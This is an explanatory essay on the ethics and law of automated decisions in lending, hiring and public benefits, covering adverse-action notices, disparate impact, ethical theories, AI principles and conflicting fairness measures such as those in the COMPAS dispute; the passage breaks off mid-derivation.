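# Ethical decision-making by AI systems in hiring, credit and public administration: frameworks, gaps and auditing

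## How automated decisions are made in hiring, lending and government

An automated decision system is software that produces a score, ranking or classification that determines or strongly influences a decision about a person. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, lenders to approve or refuse credit, and public agencies to decide who qualifies for benefits and which claims to investigate. Some decisions are fully automated, while in other cases an employee sees the system's recommendation and may follow it closely or hardly at all.

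The software is only part of what produces an automated decision. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition from the research group AlgorithmWatch that covers the decision model, the code, the input data and "the entire environment surrounding its use". That environment often includes both a vendor, which builds or supplies the system, and a deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. A bank that writes its own scoring software is both, while an employer that rents a screening product is only a deployer and may know little about how the product works.

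Automation also changes when people can debate what is fair. A benefits officer who finds a rule too harsh for a particular family can look for a more generous reading of it. Mökander and colleagues point out that once developers have written one reading into software, ethical deliberation moves from the individual case to the design of the system. Many important choices therefore come before anyone applies, and they can look purely technical.

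### Fixed rules, trained models and language models

The simplest systems apply rules written by people. For example, an agency decides that households above a certain income do not qualify, and a programmer turns the limit into code. *When is Automated Decision Making Legitimate?* (2025), a summary of a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, notes that machine learning has no direct role in such systems. Anyone who can see the rule can object to it, though the code may implement it incorrectly.

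Developers train a predictive model by giving a program the records of past cases with known results, and the program works out which combinations of facts best predict those results. Sometimes the result is a human judgement, such as a teacher's grade for an essay or a recruiter's rating of a CV. The model then learns to imitate the people who made those judgements, including habits that none of them would have put in writing. In other cases the result is an event, such as a missed loan payment, and the model may predict it better than the staff who previously made the prediction. That helps only if the recorded event is a good stand-in for what the organisation cares about. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, treat this as a problem of validity, the social scientist's term for whether a measure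 captures what it is meant to measure. They argue that a badly posed prediction problem or unsuitable data can undermine the case for using the tool at all.

A developer trains a general-purpose language model, the technology behind chatbots, on a large body of text. A deployer then instructs it in ordinary words, for example to rate from 1 to 10 how well a CV matches a job description. The model may not have been fitted to the employer's past hires, so there may be no evidence that its ratings predict how applicants would do in the job. The employer can read the instructions, but the ratings also depend on associations that the model learned in training, which the employer cannot read. Products can also combine techniques. For example, a fixed rule might remove applicants without a required licence before a predictive model ranks the rest and a language model drafts the summaries that a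 recruiter reads.

### One loan application, step by step

Take a woman who asks a US bank for a car loan. The bank and its figures are invented; the legal duties are real.

Long before anyone applies for a loan, the bank chooses what to predict. It might choose the chance that a borrower falls 90 days behind within two years, the profit on each loan, or the chance that repayments push the borrower into hardship. Each of these targets would favour different applicants. Choosing among them is the first value judgement, and the one least likely to be reconsidered in later checks, because every later step starts from the chosen target.

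The bank then needs data, and it has records of its past borrowers. Applicants it refused never had the chance to repay, so the records show no outcome for them. If loan officers once turned away creditworthy applicants from one part of town, the model has few repaid loans from there to learn from. When the bank chooses whose records to use, it also chooses whose past treatment will influence the model's decisions.

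The developers select features, the facts that the model may use, from the raw records. The applicant's features include her income, existing debts, the age of her car and how long she has lived at her address. Length of residence may well help predict repayment, but it also counts against people who rent or have recently moved, and a feature like this can act as a proxy for a trait, such as race, that the bank may not lawfully use.

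The model puts her chance of default at 18%. Whether that is too high depends on a cut-off, or threshold, which no model can supply. Say the bank earns $1,000 on a loan that a borrower repays and loses $5,000 on a default. If *p* is the chance of default, its expected gain is:

$1,000 × (1 − *p*) − $5,000 × *p*

The gain falls to zero when *p* is one sixth, or about 17%. At 18% the bank expects to lose $80, so a lender that cared only about profit would refuse her. Yet if the estimate is right, 82 of every 100 applicants like her would have repaid. The calculation leaves out the harm of refusing those 82 people, and a bank that included it would set a higher cut-off.

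This bank automatically approves applicants below 14%, refuses those above 20%, and sends those in between to a loan officer. Someone had to decide how wide to make that middle band, whether the officer may override the model in both directions, and whether she has enough time and information to disagree with it. In this case, she reviews the file and refuses the application.

CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, requires the bank to notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her complete application. The bank must give the specific, principal reasons for refusing her or tell her that she has a right to request them. It cannot simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Because her case fell into the grey band, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the officer's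 own assessment. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes one acceptable way to choose the scoring reasons, which is to compare her points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. The letter may then give a reason as just "length of residence", since the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. By requiring only the name of the factor, the regulator has also made a value judgement about how much explanation a person deserves.

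The last stage is an appeal, if there is one. The notification rule requires the bank to give the applicant its reasons, but not to hold a hearing or reconsider its decision. She can correct an error in her records, complain to the federal agency that the letter must name, or try another lender.

### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

In lending, one company usually makes the decision. A rejected applicant loses money or time, and has a right to know why she was refused. She can often apply elsewhere the same week, although that helps less if the next lender relies on the same faulty record.

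Hiring decisions are spread across more people and systems. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which searches for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue. An employer submits a vacancy, and a single analyst at the agency turns the requirements into filters and keywords and runs a search. The platform returns some profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews and chooses. The vendor did not disclose its matching and ranking logic to the agency or the auditors. The agency kept no record of the keywords, the profiles the search left out, or the analyst's reasons for passing over candidates.

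A candidate missing from the search results has lost a chance at a job and probably does not know it. In the United States, the main federal law against job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It allows a rejected applicant to bring a discrimination claim but gives her no general right to an explanation, so she has to suspect discrimination before she can use the law.

Unlike job seekers and borrowers, people who need public benefits have nowhere else to apply. If a state agency wrongly cuts a family's food benefits, the family may have less to eat within weeks. Procedural rights are correspondingly stronger. The federal food-benefit rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, require at least 10 days' notice before a cut takes effect, with the reason in easily understandable language and a right to a fair hearing. Under the rules of Oklahoma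 DHS, the state's human services department, a household that requests its hearing within those 10 days keeps its benefits at the old level in the meantime, unless it waives them or its certification period runs out. For Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, eCFR's *§ 431.210 Content of notice* goes further by requiring the notice to state the specific reasons for the action and the specific regulation, or change in law, behind it. An agency that relies on a predictive score has to connect that score to a legal rule, which may be difficult when the model's developers never had one in mind.

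### Measuring discrimination

The law forbids discrimination against protected groups, meaning people who share a trait such as race, sex or age. Discrimination under Title VII can take two forms, according to the law firm Ogletree. Disparate treatment is treating a person worse because of a protected trait, as when a recruiter filters out women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others without adequate justification, even if no one intended it to. European law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination.

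A disparate impact claim begins with counting. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a screening test, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women pass. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable outcome. The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the group selected most often:

- Men's selection rate: 50 ÷ 100 = 0.50
- Women's selection rate: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40
- Women's impact ratio: 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

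The usual standard for this ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978. According to the text maintained by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces Title VII, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a measured disparity that calls for justification. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, so the rule does not flag it. If one fewer woman had passed, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the rule would have flagged it. The EEOC's later guidance, *Title VII and AI* (2023), discussed how existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI.

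Analysts also test for statistical significance, because a verdict is weak if one person's test result could change it. A difference is statistically significant if a gap at least that large would rarely arise by chance when both groups had the same prospects. "Rarely" usually means less than 5% of the time.

In the example, chance would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more about one time in six, so the result is not significant. If 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women passed, the ratio would still be 0.8, but chance would produce such a gap less than once in ten thousand times. The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. For the better-paid vacancies in Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell found that 6.74% of women and 8.12% of men reached the shortlist, a ratio of 0.829. This passes the four-fifths test, but with so many candidates the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

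Under the 1978 guidelines, smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant. Larger ones may not count if the numbers are small or if a special recruiting drive has made the applicant pool untypical. Federal agencies will not usually examine the separate steps of a selection process that shows no adverse impact overall, so a screening tool that favors one group can go unexamined if a later interview stage evens out the totals.

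Even a large and significant disparity does not alone prove unlawful discrimination. Once a claimant has identified a practice that causes the disparity, the employer can defend it by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For example, a lifting test for ambulance crews might pass far fewer women than men and still be lawful. The claimant can then propose a less discriminatory alternative, such as another test or model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The impact ratio, which measures the disparity, is also only one of several measures of fairness, some of which conflict with each other.

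The four-fifths rule has also always been guidance, because Title VII lets the commission make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, as its own regulatory plan, EEOC (2026), acknowledges. US agencies have also turned against disparate impact. The Department of Justice dropped it from its rules for federally funded programmes in December 2025, as Ogletree reports. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the hiring guidelines went to the White House for review in 2026. Federal credit rules dropped the theory from July 21, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Title VII itself is unchanged, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses, and private claimants can still sue under it.

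Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, so anyone assessing harm has to look at the organisation using it. A prior question is whether to automate a decision at all, which the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats as a matter of legitimacy, separate from how a system treats one group relative to another. For example, a hiring tool could select men and women at identical rates and still use criteria unrelated to the job.

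### From a value to a duty

Many people would agree that someone refused credit deserves to know why, and the credit rule gives that view legal force. It sets a deadline and minimum content for the bank's refusal letter, and gives the applicant a named federal agency to complain to. The reasons in the letter must match the factors that the lender actually scored, which an examiner with access to the system can check.

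Most ethical commitments about automated decisions lack a mechanism for checking and enforcing them. By 2021, Mökander and colleagues had counted more than 75 organisations with published voluntary guidelines, and found that industry lacked both the incentives and the tools to turn principles into verifiable criteria. They propose ethics-based audits. An audit is a structured check of a system, and of the organisation around it, against a stated norm. In an ethics-based audit, that norm is a set of ethical principles, which may require more than the law does, while other audits check a system against a legal rule. An audit can help turn a stated value into an enforced duty only if someone has enough access to carry it out and someone has the power to act on a bad result.

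## Ethical theories and published principles, and why they do not settle cases

Suppose the woman would have repaid the car loan that the bank refused her. The bank estimated her chance of default at 18%, which was accurate on average for people with her record but wrong about her.

Four long-standing approaches in ethics give different answers about whether the bank treated her badly, and each implies that the bank should change a different part of its process.

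### One refusal under four theories

A consequentialist judges a decision by its results for everyone it affects. The bank's break-even calculation covered only its own profit, so a consequentialist adds the borrower's side. Say that a borrower who repays gains $2,000 from having the car, because she can reach a better job, and that a borrower who defaults loses $3,000 through repossession and a damaged credit record. (These figures are as invented as the bank's.) If *p* is the chance of default, the expected gain from lending is now:

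($1,000 + $2,000) × (1 − *p*) − ($5,000 + $3,000) × *p*

At 18% that is a gain of $1,020, and lending stays worthwhile until *p* reaches about 27%, so the bank should raise its cut-off. But suppose a default costs the borrower $12,000, because she loses her job along with the car. The break-even point then drops to 15%, and the bank should turn away some people on whom it expects to make money. In both versions, the bank owes this woman nothing for having been wrong about her in particular. A mistaken refusal is a loss, and the bank should pay for extra checks only while they do more good than the money would do elsewhere.

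People who start from duties of respect, a tradition that goes back to Kant, think the bank must give her its actual reasons, in a form she can answer, whatever the totals show. Someone with the power to change the decision must then consider her answer. A letter that reads "length of residence" is not enough. If she moved three times because her employer kept relocating her, she has a good reply but nobody to give it to. The bank could keep its cut-off, but it would have to explain why the factor counted against her and let the loan officer act on what she says.

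A stronger version of this duty would require the bank to judge her as an individual rather than as a member of a statistical class. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) cites Frederick Schauer for the opposing view, that every assessment of an individual involves some generalisation. A loan officer who meets her and finds her reliable draws on experience with other people who seemed reliable. So the duty can hardly forbid generalising, but it can require the bank to consider relevant evidence she offers about herself.

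Equality of opportunity concerns the chances people had before the decision. A bank meets the narrow form of this standard by assessing everyone on the same relevant criteria. A more demanding form also takes into account how people came to meet those criteria. Someone whose parents helped with a deposit is more likely to own a home and stay in it, and so to do well on length of residence. A bank applying the more demanding form might accept a record of rent paid on time in place of length of residence. It might also make small trial loans in the part of town that is missing from its repayment records.

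Procedural justice concerns how the bank reaches its decision. It usually requires rules that are set in advance and apply equally to everyone, accurate facts, and an impartial person to hear the applicant's side. A proceduralist would therefore add an appeal, which US credit law does not require. She would also give the officer who handles the middle band written instructions and require the officer to record the reasons for each decision. If the woman then lost a fair appeal, the refusal would stand, even though she would have repaid.

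All four approaches would have the bank correct a wrong entry in her credit file, which has few drawbacks. They disagree when a remedy has more serious drawbacks. If she persuades the officer to make an exception, the officer has honoured the duty to consider her answer, but applicants who do not know that they can argue, or cannot take a morning off work to do it, still get the standard result. A proceduralist or someone who cares about equal opportunity may object to that. A consequentialist would abolish exceptions unless the people who got them repaid more often than the score predicted.

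Ethical theories divide differently over whether to drop length of residence from the model. Dropping it helps renters, but if the feature does predict default, the bank will refuse more people who would have repaid or make more loans that end in repossession. An egalitarian might accept those extra mistakes, while a consequentialist would count each one as a loss. The bank could measure the trade-off with better repayment data, but it would still have to decide whether helping renters justifies the extra mistakes.

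### What makes discrimination wrong

Suppose also that counting length of residence leads the bank to refuse Black applicants more often than white ones. A US lawyer would think of disparate impact. Philosophers ask what makes discrimination wrong, and their answers determine what evidence would show that the bank had wrongfully discriminated.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard definitions tie discrimination to socially salient groups, meaning groups that shape how people deal with each other in important settings. Race defines such a group, but toenail length does not. On that definition, Black applicants may have a complaint of discrimination as such, while people who move house often may not. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson disputes the requirement of a salient group. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) describes his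 view that discrimination is treating someone worse than another person because of a perceived difference between them. Because this broad definition includes refusing a driving licence to someone who cannot see, Eidelson adds that discrimination is wrong when it fails to respect the victim's standing as a person.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, sorts the main accounts into those that appeal to harm, to disrespect and to unequal social relations. On the harm-based account, discrimination is bad because it makes its victims worse off. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (2023) connects this account to utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism, and the disrespect-based account to Kant. It also repeats Lippert-Rasmussen's point that discriminating against someone and discriminating in someone's favour are morally symmetrical if harm is what matters, but not if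 disrespect is.

The harm-based account needs a baseline, because "worse off" means worse off than in some other situation. It also faces the objection that discrimination can be wrong without harming anyone. If a lender turns away a Black applicant out of contempt and she gets a cheaper loan elsewhere that afternoon, most people would still say he wronged her.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman's theory covers this case. As *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* summarises it, discrimination is wrong when it demeans people and the discriminator has real power over them, regardless of how the victims feel about it. On this view, a lender's discrimination is still demeaning even if the applicant can borrow from another lender.

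All theories that depend on the decider's attitude are harder to apply to software, because a credit model has no feelings about applicants. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) discusses accounts by Richard Arneson, Thomas Scanlon and others on which the wrong consists of animosity or systematic preference towards a group, and concludes that they do not transfer naturally to algorithms. Hellman's theory is easier to apply, since a practice can demean people whatever anyone intended. Eidelson's can perhaps apply to the people behind the model. If managers learned of the disparity and did not bother to look for its cause, they arguably gave Black applicants' interests too little weight.

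Under the harm-based account, an investigator would need to find out what happened to the applicants after the bank refused them. Under Hellman's theory, she would examine local history to see whether the refusals repeat an old pattern of exclusion, and under Eidelson's, she would examine the bank's emails and minutes. An impact ratio is relevant mainly to harm, and even there it counts refusals without showing how they affected applicants. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* also treats fairness-aware machine learning, the field that builds statistical fairness into models, as a response to the harm-based account. A bank could pass every such statistical test and still be open to the charge of disrespect.

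### When every lender uses the same model

One bank's mistake seems tolerable partly because the woman can try another lender. Hellman and the philosopher Kathleen Creel built an argument on that point in 2022.

They first claim that an arbitrary decision by a single employer or lender wrongs nobody. By "arbitrary" they mean that the selection method serves the decider's own aims badly. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is running her business poorly, but applicants have no right to have her run it well. Refusing someone because of her race is wrong for other reasons, and so is breaking a promise to use the advertised criteria. If a thousand managers each have a different quirk, the damage is limited because someone who fails with one can succeed with another.

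If one algorithm replaces all thousand managers, the same quirk applies everywhere, and a person whom the algorithm misjudges may lose access to a whole area of life. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary tool lacks. A tool that works well has some justification because it serves the company's aims, but that may not be enough if the exclusion is wide. The people excluded need not belong to any protected group, so a model can score well on the usual fairness measures and still repeatedly shut out the same individuals.

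They favour breaking up the uniformity. Developers can often build several models that predict about equally well but make mistakes about different people. A lender could pick one of these at random for each application, with little or no loss of accuracy, so nobody would fail every time because of the same flaw.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) treats the concern as one of equality of opportunity, because shared models and data create severe bottlenecks that people must pass through to reach jobs, credit and other valued goods. It reports that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies use the same résumé-screening service. The market is therefore concentrated, although customers of the service may still set it up differently.

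Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find the exclusion argument weaker than it looks. They mostly consider hiring, where the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten go without whether employers share one ranking or each have their own, though sharing a ranking changes which ten. Under a shared ranking, an applicant who comes second at one firm moves up at the next because the top-ranked applicant has already taken a job.

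For someone who knows nothing about the algorithms, the risk that any given racial group will be shut out entirely is the same whether firms share one ranking or use separate ones. A single algorithm could easily have a bias that 90 different ones would not all have, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that under separate rankings a person can fail without anyone ranking her low. She could come second on all 90 lists and get nothing if each firm has a different favourite. Separate algorithms are safer if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, and a shared one is safer if none of them does.

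They also reject a claim from Creel's later work that applicants have no chance at a job if software filters them out before a human sees their applications. They reply that a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance when the season began.

Uniformity may have other drawbacks, however. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when several deciders adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the one each would otherwise have used. Several independent assessments together contain more information than one shared assessment. Hedden and Raghavan accepted this result and simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. Separate assessments led to better hires than one shared assessment of similar quality, but a shared assessment that averaged all the separate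 ones did best. They concede that such averaging may be impractical.

The objection they find most compelling is that a platform that always recommends the candidates who look best gets no data showing it was wrong about the others, just as a bank sees no repayments from people it refused. Using several separate systems gives more chances to find these mistakes. In simulations with 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, separate systems again did better than a single system of the same quality, and pooling the information again removed most or all of the advantage.

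Hedden and Raghavan's reply on exclusion assumes a fixed number of places, which fits lending less well. They extend their conclusion to credit because, "to a first approximation", creditors have a certain amount of money to lend. But the bank in the example approves anyone whose risk is low enough, and they grant that if every firm accepted all applicants above a fixed score, separate algorithms would leave fewer people rejected everywhere.

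Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses one creditworthy applicant in ten. If they share a model, one in ten gets no loan from any of them. If their mistakes are independent, only one in 100,000 does. Independent mistakes also help people who will default. If each lender wrongly approves one in ten of them, 41% can get a loan by trying all five, and lenders who noticed the losses would tighten their cut-offs. In practice, even lenders with different models make overlapping mistakes, because they rely on much the same credit records.

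Creel and Hellman's argument therefore has some force in lending, though less than the simplest calculations suggest. It seems strongest for public benefits, where everyone who qualifies has a legal right to them and a single agency decides. Only records can show how often real applicants are refused everywhere they apply.

### What 84 sets of principles have in common

Companies and governments that want to commit to ethical AI usually publish principles rather than choose a moral theory, because people who hold different theories can agree to the same principles.

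Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for published AI ethics principles and found 84 documents, 88% of which appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had produced one of its own. The researchers coded each document for the values it mentioned and grouped the codes under eleven principles.

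| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 49% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% |
| Trust | 28 | 33% |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% |

No principle appears in every document, but five appear in more than half. These figures only count mentions, and Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed over how to interpret each principle, why it matters, whom and what it covers, and how to carry it out.

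For transparency, some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, and others wanted them to disclose a system's limitations or that they were using AI. For justice, some called for more accurate and diverse data and others for a right to challenge decisions. Some of these documents would let the woman who was refused a loan appeal, while others would call for better training data. Preferences also varied by type of issuer. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, while proposals for technical solutions to transparency came mostly from the private sector.

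Some of the recommendations conflict. Collecting more data about more people may reduce bias, but it is hard to reconcile with giving those people control over their data. According to Jobin and colleagues, it remained unclear which principles should take priority, how to resolve conflicts between them, and who should enforce them.

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, were more encouraged by what they found. They took six prominent documents, which contained 47 principles in all, and sorted every one under five headings. Four come from medical ethics:

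- Beneficence means promoting well-being and, in some of the documents, protecting the planet.
- Non-maleficence means avoiding harm, with particular attention to privacy and security.
- Autonomy means that people keep the power to decide which decisions to delegate, and can take them back.
- Justice covers the fair sharing of benefits and the removal of unfair discrimination.

They added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how the system works) with accountability (who is responsible for how it works). It supports the other four because nobody can tell whether a system is harmful or unjust without some understanding of what it does.

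The framework is a useful checklist for the bank. Explicability, for example, would require the bank to name a person who is accountable for the scoring model, which the credit rules on refusal letters do not require. But the 47 principles fit under five headings partly because the headings are broad. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that the meaning of each one is contested. A consequentialist and an egalitarian could both endorse "justice" and still disagree about length of residence.

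### Why medicine is different

Doctors have worked with four of these principles for decades. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives four reasons to doubt that AI developers could do the same.

Doctors share a common aim, the health of the patient, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. A data scientist who builds a bank's credit model works for the bank, whose managers answer to shareholders, and the applicant is not her client. Deciding what is ethical then becomes a contest between interests instead of a shared task.

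Doctors also inherit an account of what a good doctor does, which their profession worked out over centuries, often after terrible abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses in American research. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account. They may also never see the people their choices affect.

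Mittelstadt is also concerned about how principles are translated into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and detailed policies that turn "respect autonomy" into a consent procedure, and doctors seldom consult the bare principle. AI developers lack methods for doing this that have been shown to work outside universities. Agreeing on a principle does not mean agreeing on the rules derived from it, because each step involves a new choice that needs its own defence.

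Finally, a negligent doctor can lose her licence or face a malpractice claim, whereas most software engineers need no licence and can carry on working even if a professional body expels them. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies and found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

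This last argument is weaker for lending than for AI in general. Banks already have legal duties to applicants, and Mittelstadt acknowledges that regulation binds developers in some sectors. The argument is stronger for vendors of hiring software, whose staff may have no legal relationship with the candidates they help to rank. Mittelstadt's proposals include licences for developers of high-risk systems, independent ethical audits, and more attention to the ethics of businesses than to the conduct of individual engineers.

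One of the two main replies from defenders of principles is that principles can form the basis of law. Floridi and Cowls offer their framework as a basis for future laws, technical standards and best practice, and Mittelstadt agrees that principles would have succeeded if they led to binding duties towards the people affected. The value of principles then depends on what legislators do next, and Mittelstadt warns that voluntary commitments can give policymakers a reason not to legislate.

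The other reply is that principles shape a profession's habits of thought. Written rules never cover everything, and people follow them more willingly when they accept their purpose. A doctor who believes in patient autonomy, for example, will make sure that a patient understands the operation rather than just get a signature. Medicine did change in this way after the American Medical Association's paternalistic code of 1847, as respect for autonomy grew with the help of principles taught to medical students. But medicine also had licensing boards and ethics committees, so we cannot tell from its history what effect the principles would have had alone.

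### An experiment with a code of ethics

Experiments can partly test the claim about habits of thought. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the largest professional bodies in computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

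Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of 34 students and 56 professionals that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, most based on dilemmas developers had posted online, and for each chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

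The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during official tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. Among students, the figures were 5 of 29 and 7 of 34. These differences are small and in opposite directions, as chance would produce.

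With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect and would usually miss a shift of ten percentage points. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general reminder. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. Reading a code once is also a poor substitute for years of training in a profession that takes it seriously, so the result does little to weaken the argument about professional culture. It is evidence against the simpler hope that handing developers a document will change their decisions. McNamara and colleagues note that in other fields, several earlier studies found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, while others found no effect.

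They did find one difference. When asked whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. The researchers had not assigned anyone to know about the scandal, so the 19 may have differed in other ways, such as already having a stronger interest in ethics. Still, Volkswagen had by then paid about $30 billion, and people may learn more from a story with consequences than from a list of values.

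### Five links between a principle and practice

Participants in the experiment did not have to worry that a colleague would check their answers or that they would be penalized for a bad one. A principle binds a lender in practice when it comes with a norm specific enough to measure, a party responsible for meeting it, evidence of whether they have, someone to check that evidence, and a sanction for failure. The duty to explain a credit refusal has all five, while a typical published promise to lend fairly may have none.

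| Link | Duty to give reasons for a credit refusal | Voluntary promise to lend fairly |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable norm | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them, within 30 days | None until someone chooses a definition of fairness |
| Responsible party | The lender | Often unclear: the bank, its vendor or individual developers |
| Evidence | The letter and the scoring records | Decisions and outcomes by group, if the bank collects them |
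| Checker | A federal examiner | Nobody outside the bank, unless it invites them |
| Sanction | Enforcement by the regulator | Bad publicity, if anyone finds out |

An ethics-based audit often forces an organisation to settle on a norm and can provide someone to check compliance with it, but it cannot by itself penalise violations.

Laws can also lack something they need to be enforced. European law forbids indirect discrimination and gives courts the power to act on it, so the norm, the responsible party, the checker and the sanction all exist, but evidence can be hard to get. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a bank customer whose loan application an algorithm rejects. She knows about her own refusal, but without figures for other applicants she cannot see whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of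 women, so she may never learn that she has a case. Trade secrets may keep the system closed to her, and even the experts who built it may not know how it will behave on new data.

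## Fairness measures that cannot all be met

A bank can treat men and women equally on one measure of fairness and very unequally on another. Suppose a court orders the bank to release its figures, so that the customer whose loan an algorithm rejected can compare women's applications with men's. She would have to choose whether to compare the share of each sex that the bank refused, the share of refused applicants who were creditworthy, or the share of creditworthy applicants whom the bank refused.

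*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the problem to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that these definitions conflict. The debate resumed in 2016 over software that scores criminal defendants.

### Four measures

Take a model that flags loan applicants who seem likely to default, and a bank that refuses everyone with a flag. Statisticians call a flag a "positive", although it is bad news for the applicant. Each applicant falls into one of four boxes:

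| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| No flag (approved) | True negative (TN) | False negative (FN) |
| Flag (refused) | False positive (FP) | True positive (TP) |

Each fairness measure requires some quantity to be the same in every group.

| Measure | Quantity that must be equal | Ethical idea |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | (TN + FN) ÷ all applicants | Each group should get loans in proportion to its applications |
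| Equal error rates | False-positive rate, FP ÷ (FP + TN), and false-negative rate, FN ÷ (FN + TP) | People who would behave the same way should run the same risk of a mistake |
| Calibration | For every score *s*: defaulters with score *s* ÷ all applicants with score *s* | A score should mean the same thing whoever receives it |
| Equal precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | A refusal should rest on equally good evidence |

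Recall is the share of defaulters whom the model flags, or 1 minus the false-negative rate. A stricter version of calibration also requires the share of defaulters at each score to match that score, so that 18% of people with a score of 18% default.

Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still produce flags that are more precise for one group than for another. This can happen when one group's flagged members score just above the cut-off while another's score far above it.

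An auditor can calculate selection rates from the bank's decisions alone. The other measures also require repayment outcomes, which the auditor has to estimate for refused applicants, perhaps using data from a period when the bank lent more freely.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a score from 1 to 10 that courts in many parts of the United States use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its vendor was a company called Northpointe. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was back under arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above "low" as a flag and gives these results:

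| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion, arguing that a flag was about equally accurate for both races. ProPublica accepted that about 60% of flagged defendants in each group reoffended, but it still objected to the error rates. Both sides accepted the figures but disagreed about which ones measured fairness.

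### Why different base rates force a conflict

Chouldechova showed that no score with Northpointe's kind of equality could have satisfied ProPublica. Take a group of *N* loan applicants with base rate *p*:

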